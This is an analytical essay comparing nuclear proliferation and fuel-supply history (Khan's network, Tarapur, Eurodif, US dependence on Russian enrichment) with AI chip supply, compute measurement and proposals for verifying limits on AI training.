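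The stolen design may have slowed Pakistan down. The political scientist Montgomery explains in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge and had to change all its enrichment plans when it switched to Khan's. Urenco had already abandoned Khan's design. The drawings were incomplete and inaccurate, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Montgomery reports Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took two years on average.

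The comparison does not isolate the effect of copying a foreign design. Khan's machine was more complex, so it would presumably have taken anyone longer. Some of the countries behind the two-year average also had much stronger industries than Pakistan, which might have needed more than two years even for a simple machine. Khan boasted of having working prototypes within two years, but he may have exaggerated, and a prototype is not a finished design. Still, the estimate suggests that having someone else's advanced drawings did not save Pakistan time.

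Iran had similar trouble. Between 1985 and 1997 it obtained about 2,000 parts and some partly assembled units from abroad. It told inspectors that its machines kept crashing and blamed the quality of the parts. Iran recognised that the design was poor, but according to Montgomery it could not test its first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, more than twenty years after its first deal with the network.

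North Korea chose better, picking a more advanced Pakistani centrifuge and moving quickly to making the parts at home, which it was probably doing by 2009. Pakistan, Libya and Iran were all slow to make their own parts, and a state that cannot do so has to go back to its suppliers whenever machines fail. Pakistan eventually learned to, and from 1987 its scientists were publishing papers on how to build more difficult centrifuges. But even North Korea's purchases did not bring forward its first nuclear test, in 2006, because that bomb used plutonium.

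### Montgomery's case that the purchases backfired

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Diffusion occurs when a new user gets access to the technology, adoption when the user puts it into production or widespread use, and integration when the user changes its existing systems to make room for it. Stabilisation covers what others do to contain or reverse the spread. Libya achieved diffusion by buying equipment, but by 2002 it had barely begun adoption, with one successful test and three unfinished sets of machines, and it never reached integration.

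Montgomery uses "absorption capacity" for the general resources a buyer needs to adopt an invention, such as money, the ability to concentrate on a problem and experiment with it, and mature organisations. He treats tacit knowledge and a poor fit between the technology and local industry as separate obstacles. A design that depends on precision engineering is of little use in a country that has none. Integration can also fail because of bad government, a point on which Montgomery draws on Hymans among others, or because the ruler does not want the bomb very much. He suspects the latter was true of Libya, which may have valued its programme partly as a bargaining chip.

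Much of this suggests that purchases may achieve little. Montgomery goes further and argues that they slowed the programmes down. States went to Khan because they doubted their own industry and wanted quick results, but they got a demanding machine, second-hand parts and no quality control. Kemp's wider study of centrifuge programmes lends this some support, since it implies that many states could have taken a simpler route.

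But showing that buying slowed a state down requires knowing how fast it would have gone otherwise. Libya had already failed for more than a decade before its first complete centrifuge arrived, so the purchase had little progress to delay. Pakistan is a better case for Montgomery because it had an alternative plan and dropped it. It is hard to say whether buying slowed Iran down.

The evidence that buying exposed the programmes is stronger. Khan's customers used the same kinds of parts, so governments that had learned to recognise one order could recognise the next. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they stopped a ship carrying parts they had tracked from the factory. One German supplier let slip at his trial in 1998 that he had been helping German intelligence monitor Pakistan's purchases. According to Breivik and Toft, Khan kept ordering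 from the supplier's firm until 2001.

What governments learned about the centrifuges also helped them sabotage Iran's enrichment plant, most famously with the computer virus Stuxnet. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, "a nonproliferation success". That verdict seems strong for a trade that began by equipping Pakistan, but it is easier to defend for later customers.

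### Kroenig's case that nuclear help works

The statistical evidence points the other way. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) studies what Kroenig calls sensitive nuclear assistance, in which a capable supplier state helps another state design or build nuclear weapons, supplies it with significant amounts of weapon-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He compiled yearly records for 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 12 that had received such assistance.

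Three of the 12 countries that got help (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, as did six of the other 144. Those shares are 25 per cent and about 4 per cent, but the comparison is crude because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kroenig therefore used a hazard model, which estimates how a country's circumstances change its chance of getting the bomb in a given year if it does not already have it. He controlled for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and openness to trade.

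Sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquisition by 711 per cent, to about eight times what it was without assistance. When Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the risk rose by 338 per cent, to a little over four times. When he used matching, which compares countries that had received help with the most similar countries that had not, the estimated increase was more than 1,200 per cent.

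With only nine nuclear powers to analyze, the exact figures deserve little weight. The standard error for Kroenig's main estimate is consistent with a risk anywhere from about 2 to about 28 times as high. The direction of the result is more reliable, since it stayed the same when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time.

The suppliers help explain why three countries succeeded where Libya did not. All three had help from governments, and that help included people. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and let Israelis watch French weapon tests. The Soviet Union sent China parts for plants and trained its technicians. In Kroenig's account, the Chinese technicians at Kahuta, in Pakistan, stayed until the enrichment plant was fully operational. He offers this as an answer to Montgomery's earlier work on tacit knowledge, since a supplier that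 builds and even runs a plant for its client can pass on skill as well as equipment.

None of Khan's three known customers had a bomb in 2000, when Kroenig's data end. Kroenig and Montgomery therefore disagree less than they seem to. Kroenig's positive result rests on governments that committed themselves to an ally or client, while Montgomery's case study concerns a commercial network. The difference was not absolute, because the network promised Libya technical help with assembling and running its plant, but there is little sign that this help was of much use.

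The same distinction may explain why they disagree about secrecy. Kroenig argues that foreign help lets a state advance before anyone can stop it. By the time American intelligence understood the extent of Israel's programme, Washington had few options left. Israel had one main supplier, which had its own reasons to keep quiet, whereas Libya depended on a chain of brokers and workshops, and a single informer or recognisable shipment could expose its programme.

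Kroenig's figures also support the idea of absorption capacity, though he does not use the term. He counts a country as having industrial capacity if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Countries above that line had about 31 times the risk of acquiring the bomb of similar countries below it. This suggests that a buyer's own economy matters a great deal, though its effect can't be compared directly with that of foreign help because the two measures are not on a common scale. Montgomery believes that states seeking help are often those least able to use it. In Kroenig's data, however, about three-quarters of the yearly records for countries that had received help were above the industrial line, compared with less than a quarter of the others, so Libya may have been an unusually weak buyer.

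### Civilian help

In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) found that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they face a security threat. He analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 statistically and added short case studies of India and Pakistan. The finding applies even to help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying reactors. Fuhrmann argues that a research reactor and other civilian equipment that the United States supplied to Iran before 1979 indirectly aided later weapons work there.

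Fuhrmann's finding fits the view that skill matters more than equipment, since training gives a country people who can learn to run other technology. But the question is not settled. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief, reports that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Fuhrmann counted agreements and the brief is about energy programmes, so both could be right. Training also doesn't guarantee that a country gains the skills it needs. Libya signed contracts with the Soviet Union for research and training in the early 1980s, and its technicians still could not build a centrifuge.

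### Buying the plant and buying the product

Nearly everything Khan's network sold Libya for enrichment was a means of producing enriched uranium. Buying centrifuges spared Khan's customers part of the design work, but they still had to install the machines, link many of them together, keep them running and replace those that broke. A state without people who could do this was not much better off with 10,000 centrifuges on order than with 20 on site.

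Buying a finished product, by contrast, does spare a state the work of making it. According to the IAEA, Libya imported more than 2,200 tonnes of yellowcake between 1978 and 1981 but never acquired the ability to turn it into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges need. In 1986 it bought a plant for other kinds of uranium processing, assembled part of it and never ran it. In 2000 and 2001 it bought about two tonnes of the gas through Khan's network. Libya had asked about 20 tonnes but could get only what its suppliers delivered. By Kroenig's account, Pakistan received a more valuable product in the 1980s, when China gave it significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. Pakistan needed no centrifuges for that amount of material.

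Like the gas, an AI chip arrives ready for use, and the buyer needs none of TSMC's skill in making it. But a developer buys chips to produce something else, as a state buys centrifuges, and has to keep thousands of them working together, which Libya never managed to do with its centrifuges.

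## What did countries that bought nuclear fuel come to depend on?

About thirty countries generate nuclear power, and most of them have never tried to enrich uranium. Fewer than half enrich it now, and the rest buy enrichment abroad year after year. These buyers are a better guide to a chip buyer's position than any bomb programme, such as Libya's, which tried and failed to enrich uranium, because their trade is lawful and routine.

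Buying enrichment is also cheap compared with building a plant. Enrichment is sold by the separative work unit (SWU), and a kilogram of ordinary reactor fuel takes about seven. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) shows that American reactor operators bought 13 million SWU in 2025 at an average price of $108.70, or about $15 million that year for each of the country's 94 reactors. General Matter, a Californian company, applied in September 2026 to build an enrichment plant in Kentucky for $1.5 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026). A plant of that size would serve many reactors, so building one would make sense for a country with only two or three only if it strongly distrusted its suppliers.

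### The promises a buyer makes

The buyer also has to accept conditions on what it does with the fuel. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries whose governments have signed a cooperation agreement, or "123 agreement". Since 1978, a country without nuclear weapons has normally had to accept international inspections of all its nuclear material, including whatever it bought elsewhere. It also has to promise not to use American supplies in any explosive device, and the United States can demand them back if the country tests one. The country needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the supplied material or passes it to another country.

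In the long run, buyers depend most on the supplier's consent to reprocess used fuel. Used fuel contains plutonium, so a power company cannot decide alone what to do with it, even after paying for the fuel in full. Some buyers promise more. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to enrich or reprocess at all, years before the United States began setting conditions on chip sales to Gulf states.

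Conditions like these have little effect if another seller will waive them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) explains that the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, in direct response to India's nuclear test of 1974. Its members agree on common guidelines, under which buyers should accept inspections and provide physical security, and sellers should be cautious about exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own law.

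The United States at first struggled to get the other exporters to cooperate. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) describes how France and West Germany, both American allies, resisted because they had their own nuclear business to protect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not make inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities a general condition of supply until 1992.

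### Tarapur: a contract that a later law overrode

India's Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai, shows what can happen to a buyer with one supplier and a firm contract. The United States and India signed a cooperation agreement in August 1963, and General Electric built two 210-megawatt reactors, which entered commercial service in 1969. Prime Minister Morarji Desai explained in the Lok Sabha (1978), India's lower house, that the agreement obliged the United States to supply all the enriched uranium Tarapur needed. India had agreed to run the station only on that uranium.

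The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur. Tarapur was under inspection through an agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/154*, that took effect in January 1971. But the United States had leverage at Tarapur, and in 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made inspection of all a country's nuclear facilities a condition of American nuclear exports. India refused. By the time Desai spoke that March, the American regulator had reportedly delayed a shipment.

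The United States was slow to cut off India's fuel. President Carter overruled the regulator more than once, and in 1980 the Senate let a shipment go ahead by only two votes. Business India (1993) dates the end of American fuel to 1983, ten years before the contract was due to expire, and objects that Washington applied the 1978 law retroactively. It also reports that an American embargo on spare parts forced the operators to cut each reactor's output from 210 to 160 megawatts, a loss of nearly a quarter. Replacement fuel did not restore that output, because India depended on the reactors' maker for parts as well as on the enricher for fuel.

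France took over the fuel supply with American agreement, and its first delivery arrived in May 1983. In the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), members of the upper house asked whether France had added conditions to those of 1963. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, an American legal brief, treated France as little more than Washington's delegate. It argued that the United States could suspend deliveries through France until India accepted the American view of who controlled the plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel. It urged Washington to act soon, because the United States could no longer threaten to stop deliveries once the supply contract ended in 1993.

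In 1993 France stopped supplying India with uranium too. India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium* reported that France might continue if India signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have meant opening all its facilities to inspectors. India did not sign. China, which had not yet joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, sold India fuel for Tarapur in the mid-1990s. Russia did the same in 2001, citing an exception for reactor safety that most other members of the group thought did not apply.

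India found a replacement each time, and its exposure was limited anyway. Desai told parliament that the country's other nuclear power stations had different designs and did not need enriched uranium. India had chosen reactors that run on natural uranium partly to avoid this kind of dependence. AI developers at the frontier have no equivalent choice, because every competitive training run needs advanced chips.

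The United States eventually gave way on the main point. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes a December 2006 law that let the president exempt an agreement with India from several of the usual legal requirements. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in 2008, and in 2010 the United States consented in advance to reprocessing in dedicated plants under inspection.

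The U.S. consent for India to reprocess fuel came with conditions. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), a hostile Indian commentary, points out that the United States can suspend this consent while India's own obligations continue forever. The agreement also covers "U.S.-obligated" material, a wider term than American-made. On the commentary's reading, this stops India from using other countries' fuel in American-built reactors and then reprocessing it freely.

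### Iran's billion dollars in Eurodif

Iran tried to secure its supply by investing in the supplier. Eurodif, a joint venture founded in 1973, built a large enrichment plant in France that several countries financed and shared. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant in 1974, which entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the plant's output. Iran also paid $180 million in advance for enrichment in 1977.

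Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it no control. Only France operated the plant and had access to its technology, and only French law governed it. Iran held its shares through a holding company, Sofidif. According to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Sofidif owned a quarter of Eurodif, and Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif and France the rest.

Iran never received any fuel, at first by its own choice. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had no interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. French companies claimed compensation and tried to seize the loan repayments that France owed Iran, according to the summary of *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (1989). France returned the money in stages, including a $330 million instalment described in an Iranian report carried by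 the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

A settlement at the end of 1991 brought the total repaid to $1.6 billion, including interest. American prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so Iran recovered perhaps 60 per cent of the loan's original value.

By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later confirmed that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to Eurodif's technology and no right to take enriched uranium, though it kept its indirect shareholding. Iranian officials have cited the refusal ever since as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel.

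Their complaint has some merit, since a part-owner that cannot obtain the product has bought very little security of supply. But they leave out the cancellation and the fact that Iran had no working power reactor to use the fuel in. Its first, at Bushehr, started up in 2011 on Russian fuel.

### How the largest seller became a buyer

In the 1960s the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist world. It gradually lost that position as European plants took customers, while American plants still relied on gaseous diffusion, which used a lot of electricity. From 1993 to 2013 the United States also bought uranium that Russia had taken from dismantled warheads and diluted. The purchases helped disarmament but hurt American enrichers. The last American diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, stopped enriching in 2013.

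Only 23 per cent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025 was done in the United States. Russia supplied 26 per cent, France 18, Britain 14 and the Netherlands 8. Urenco, the European company from which Khan took his designs, runs the main commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

The U.S. Congress responded to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine with the *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act* (2024), which bans Russian low-enriched uranium until the end of 2040. The ban took effect that August, but the Secretary of Energy can waive it if a reactor or a nuclear company has no workable alternative, or if imports serve the national interest. Waivers must end by 1 January 2028. Until then the law caps imports under waivers each year, but the cap falls only from 476,536 kilograms in 2024 to 459,083 in 2027, so it does little to phase out Russian fuel before the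 cutoff.

Russia's share of American purchases has grown. S&P Global (2024) put it at about 20 per cent when the ban passed. nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026), which reproduces a Bloomberg report, puts it at almost 26 per cent in 2025 (3.28 million units), up from 17 per cent a decade earlier. At seven units a kilogram, the 2025 purchases almost exactly match that year's ceiling of 470,376 kilograms, so the waivers seem to have let in about as much as the law allowed.

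Russia has its own controls on the trade. In November 2024 it withdrew the general licence under which Tenex, its state exporter, sold to the United States. Centrus Energy (2026), an American company that resells Russian uranium, reports that this measure now runs to the end of 2027. According to World Nuclear News' *Centrus CEO eyes fuel cycle 'void'*, Centrus needed an American waiver to import the uranium, and Tenex needed a separate Russian licence for each shipment. Centrus had to make some deliveries late.

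Most of the rebuilding is too slow to meet the 2028 deadline. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) awarded $900 million each to General Matter, the French company Orano and a subsidiary of Centrus, to be paid as they reach agreed milestones. Three World Nuclear News reports describe how far the other projects had got by the autumn: *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026), *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026) and *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026).

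| Company | Site | Position in late 2026 | New capacity due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | New Mexico | Six of eight new sets of centrifuges running | By 2027 |
| Centrus | Ohio | First new centrifuge shipped in October | From 2029 |
| Orano | Tennessee | Licence review extended to June 2027 | 2031 |
| General Matter | Kentucky | Licence application submitted in September | Awaiting licence |

Urenco's expansion comes to 700,000 units a year, about a fifth of what American operators bought from Russia in 2025. The operators will have to find the rest in Europe or in their own stocks. Two-thirds of the government's money is meant for uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which many newer reactor designs need, but most of those reactors have not been built yet. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Energy Department had not documented any analysis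 of whether its awards were large enough to produce the expansion it wanted.

A country can be bound by foreign conditions even when the enrichment plant is on its own soil. The same auditors report that the United States cannot use uranium from Urenco's plant in New Mexico for military purposes, because foreign enrichment technology comes with a promise of peaceful use. That rules out fuel for the Navy's reactors and for the power reactors that make tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. The government is using old stocks, which should last until the 2040s, and expects to spend about $140 billion by 2105 on three enrichment efforts free of such promises.

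### Other sellers, stockpiles and the fuel bank

For most buyers, the best protection is a choice of sellers. Only four groups do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Rosatom in Russia, Urenco, Orano and the China National Nuclear Corporation. But enriched uranium is a standard product, so a kilogram from one can replace a kilogram from another. TSMC's customers have no such choice for the most advanced chips.

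Finished fuel is less interchangeable because each reactor design needs assemblies made to fit it. Ukraine spent years testing American-made assemblies in its Soviet-designed reactors before it could stop buying from Russia.

Buyers can also store fuel. At the end of 2025, American reactor operators owned uranium equivalent to 118 million pounds of concentrate, nearly three times what they had loaded that year. Some of it still needed enrichment, so it would not have kept every reactor running for three years. Stored uranium keeps indefinitely, whereas stored chips fall further behind the newest models each year.

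As a last resort, a country can apply to the IAEA's fuel bank, which holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. Donors including the American investor Warren Buffett and several governments gave about $150 million to set up the bank, and it received its stock in 2019. A country can buy from it at the market price if politics, rather than a commercial dispute, has interrupted its supply. To qualify, the country must accept inspections of all its nuclear material and have no unresolved breaches.

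These rules exclude the governments most likely to need the bank. India could not have used it for Tarapur, because India refused full inspections, which was why the United States stopped supplying fuel. Iran could not have used it after 2005, when the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. The bank reassures countries already on good terms with their suppliers, which may be worth doing, but those countries did not have the strongest case for enriching at home.

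### A reason to enrich at home, or an excuse

Supporters of the market can point out that political cut-offs have been rare. India lost its American supply only after it tested a nuclear device and refused inspections. Iran cancelled its own contract before France refused to supply it. Russian uranium kept arriving in the United States even while Washington was arming Ukraine. Sellers want the income and know that a customer who feels cheated will look for another supplier.

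But a buyer has to consider what a supplier could do as well as what it usually does. India had a contract for all the fuel its Tarapur reactors needed, and the US Congress changed the terms. Ordinary shortages can also make supply unreliable. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new enrichment contracts because its plants had no spare capacity, and left some foreign customers with only conditional promises. One of them, Brazil, agreed the next year to buy reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany. The United States now sees its own dependence on Russia as a risk, although it has not suffered a full cut-off. Ted Garrish, head of the Energy Department's nuclear office, told senators that domestic enrichment was "the biggest risk to the nuclear industry", according to Exchange Monitor.

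Iran's grievance looks more like an excuse, because Iran was already collecting centrifuge parts in the mid-1980s, several years before it asked Eurodif for uranium and France refused. The refusal cannot have started the programme, though it may have helped Iranian leaders defend it.

The size of a plant is another clue. Thirteen million units for 94 reactors works out at about 138,000 units a year for each, while the highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000. A plant that could supply a bomb every year would therefore meet less than 4 per cent of one large reactor's needs. A government that wants independence in fuel has to build on a large scale, and a small plant gives it very little independence but may give it a weapon. (It might sincerely mean to start small and expand, which is what makes these cases so hard to judge from outside.)

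A government cut off from foreign chips does not need an excuse to make its own. No treaty forbids it, so China can pursue replacements openly and on any scale it can afford.

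## Which part of AI development corresponds to enrichment?

A company that buys AI chips is a little like a power company buying enriched uranium and a little like Libya buying centrifuges. The power company skips enrichment, the hardest industrial step, while Libya still had to enrich uranium itself. How much work the chip buyer avoids depends on which of the two it resembles more.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few depend on which part of AI development corresponds to enrichment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Whether a chip corresponds to the nuclear material or to the machine that processes it matters little for most of these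 topics, but it matters a great deal for identifying who does the industrial work. The two supply chains can be matched in three ways.

| In the nuclear fuel cycle | Chips as enriched uranium | Chips as centrifuges | Chip factory as enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Left open | Data centre | Chip factory |
| Centrifuge | Left open | AI chip | Factory machines, such as ASML's |
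| Enriched uranium | AI chip | Trained model | AI chip |
| Who does the enriching | Left open | The developer | TSMC and its suppliers |

### Chips as enriched uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" to keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states. They argue that compute largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the force of a bomb, and cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's compute and its scores on standard tests. Officials can also count and track chips, because they are physical objects. Under their proposal, sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips and the recipient. Inspectors would visit data centres, monitor them with tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear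 inspectors use, and check that owners had scrapped their old chips.

The comparison is a fairly good guide to keeping track of chips. Its main practical weakness is that chips give off no radiation, so border detectors cannot find them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Chemical weapons may be a closer precedent, because governments control them partly by controlling precursors, the ingredients used to make them.

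In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the uranium comparison to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who called it "a lousy analogy". Huang said that China can make chips for itself, and that the same reasoning would apply to ordinary memory chips and even electricity. Patel replied that founders of Chinese AI companies complain of too little compute. He added that Huawei's 910C chip has only a half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's H200. (Huang's answer was that the Chinese use twice as many.)

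American companies have long exported enriched uranium as reactor fuel under nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements. Patel's case rested partly on the contrary claim that the United States does not want to send enriched uranium to other countries. Given these exports, the comparison supports selling chips on conditions at least as well as it supports refusing to sell them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened the decision to let Nvidia make AI chips for China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). The comparison may convey how much he thinks is at stake, but a chip is at most an ingredient or a tool, and its buyer still has to make something with it.

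### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues compare the two supply chains and match training with enrichment. An enrichment plant turns yellowcake into low- or high-enriched uranium, and training turns chips into a model of lower or higher capability. Taken literally, this makes chips the equivalent of yellowcake, which is odd because yellowcake is the material being enriched, while chips are the equipment that does the training.

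They correct this in a footnote, explaining that the work happens in the chip and that data is the material passing through it. One chip is therefore like one centrifuge, a data centre is like an enrichment plant, and training is like enrichment.

Of the three comparisons, this one best describes the physical process. A centrifuge and a chip each repeat a small operation, and neither achieves much until its owner links it to thousands of others. But the comparison also implies that the developer runs the "enrichment" itself. A company that has received 100,000 chips is roughly where Libya would have been if its whole order of centrifuges had arrived, and what happens next depends on the company's own staff.

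Renting chips makes things a little easier for a developer. A power company normally supplies its own uranium to an enrichment company and pays for the separative work. A developer that rents a cluster similarly supplies its own data and software and pays for time on the chips. But the developer's own engineers still have to run the training, whereas the enrichment company's staff run the centrifuges.

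The comparison is weakest at the end of the process, because a thief can copy a trained model without the owner noticing but can't copy enriched uranium.

### The chip factory as the enrichment plant

Hendrycks and colleagues also liken chip manufacturing to uranium enrichment, because both require intricate processes and large resources. By that comparison, the chip factory would correspond to the enrichment plant and the chip to enriched uranium. This is the version of the analogy that supports the claim that AI developers avoid the hardest industrial work of a bomb programme.

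Chip manufacturing resembles enrichment in its division of labour, since someone else builds and runs the plant and the buyer receives a finished product that it could not have made. The comparison fits less well after delivery. Fissile material accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's spending, so a government that had enough of it had already covered most of the expense of a bomb. A developer that has its chips has also spent most of its money, since Hendrycks and colleagues report that leading AI companies put the vast majority of their spending into compute, but it still has to train a model.

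Which comparison to use depends on the question. Comparing chips with centrifuges describes how the work happens, and comparing the chip factory with the enrichment plant describes who does it. Even if chips are like centrifuges, an AI developer avoids much of the difficulty because TSMC makes them. The chips work on arrival, unlike the centrifuges Khan's customers received.

### Capacity multiplied by time

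Enrichment companies and AI developers measure their work in much the same way, which is a point in favour of comparing enrichment with training. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a richer product and a poorer waste. To work out how many separative work units (SWU) this takes, engineers give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

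The value is zero for an even mixture of the two kinds of uranium and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in.

Suppose a customer wants one kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent, and the plant leaves 0.25 per cent in the waste. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent, so the plant needs 9.22 kilograms of it and discards 8.22. The values per kilogram are 2.78 for the product, 5.96 for the waste and 4.87 for the natural uranium, which gives

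2.78 + (8.22 × 5.96) − (9.22 × 4.87) ≈ 6.9 SWU

A plant with a capacity of 700,000 SWU a year, the size of Urenco's current expansion in New Mexico, performs about 173,000 SWU in ninety days, enough for 25 tonnes of this fuel.

For training, the unit is a single arithmetic operation. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 of 2022 can do. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they manage 40 per cent of their maximum. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster performs

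100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

For scale, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifteenth as much.

Both sums multiply capacity by time. A small plant can therefore do a large plant's work if its owner is willing to wait, and an inspector has to know how long the machines ran as well as how many there are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply this to training. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check the entries. The owner would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden training run. (The run in the example takes 216 million chip-hours.)

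They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because a developer might learn to spread a single training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, none of which would look suspicious alone.

### How much compute makes a weapon?

Enrichment work and compute are calculated in a similar way, but no amount of compute has the same significance as roughly 5,000 SWU, which produces the highly enriched uranium for one bomb. That figure depends on physics and the bomb's design, neither of which changes much from year to year.

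Proposed thresholds show how unsettled this is. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging level at which governments would take a closer look, and expected it to rise over time. A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations. The hundredfold gap comes from different views of the danger, and no measurement could settle it. Belfield uses compute because governments often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained or even released it.

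The amount also shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. Some of this comes in jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the requirement about sevenfold. At the average rate, a model that took 100,000 chips ninety days to train would need about 11,000 chips to train in the same time two years later.

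Enrichment has a mild version of the same effect. A customer who is short of separative work can supply more natural uranium and let the plant leave more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contains 0.30 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.25, the kilogram of fuel in the example takes 6.2 SWU instead of 6.9. But by the same formula, the kilogram would still need about 3.6 SWU even with unlimited uranium. Nobody knows whether training has a similar minimum, or what it would be.

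The civilian markets also differ. Enriched uranium sells in large quantities, but nearly all of it goes into reactors. AI chips sell in far greater numbers than a single training run requires, to companies that use them for many purposes. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. The cluster in the example would be an eighth of what that one supplier shipped in three months, though Google's chips and Nvidia's are not identical.

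Harmless uses of AI are also harder to separate from dangerous ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI chips resemble enrichment in being an essential physical input. But they point out that a power station can run on uranium that is useless for a bomb, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This slightly overstates the nuclear distinction, because the same centrifuges can make either grade of uranium. Still, an inspector can measure the grade of a uranium sample, while no comparable test sorts AI models into safe and dangerous.

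Chips look easier to control in one respect. Sastry and colleagues note that some steps in the chip supply chain have only one company, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The contrast is smaller for enrichment, because four groups do nearly all of the world's commercial enrichment.

### What happens to a stock of chips after a cut-off

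Unlike spent fuel, old chips still work, so a developer that can no longer buy new ones keeps all the compute it had, while its rivals continue to buy more.

If the leading clusters' computing capacity grows by a factor of g each year, a stock of chips that matched the leading cluster on the day of the cut-off will have 1/g^t of the leader's capacity after t years. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record computing capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which makes g about 3.3. It also estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown at about the same rate since 2022.

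Sales have grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow no faster, and the largest clusters probably won't either. The table shows both rates.

| Years since the cut-off | Share of the leader's compute if g = 3.3 | Share if g = 2.5 |
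|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 9% | 16% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1% |

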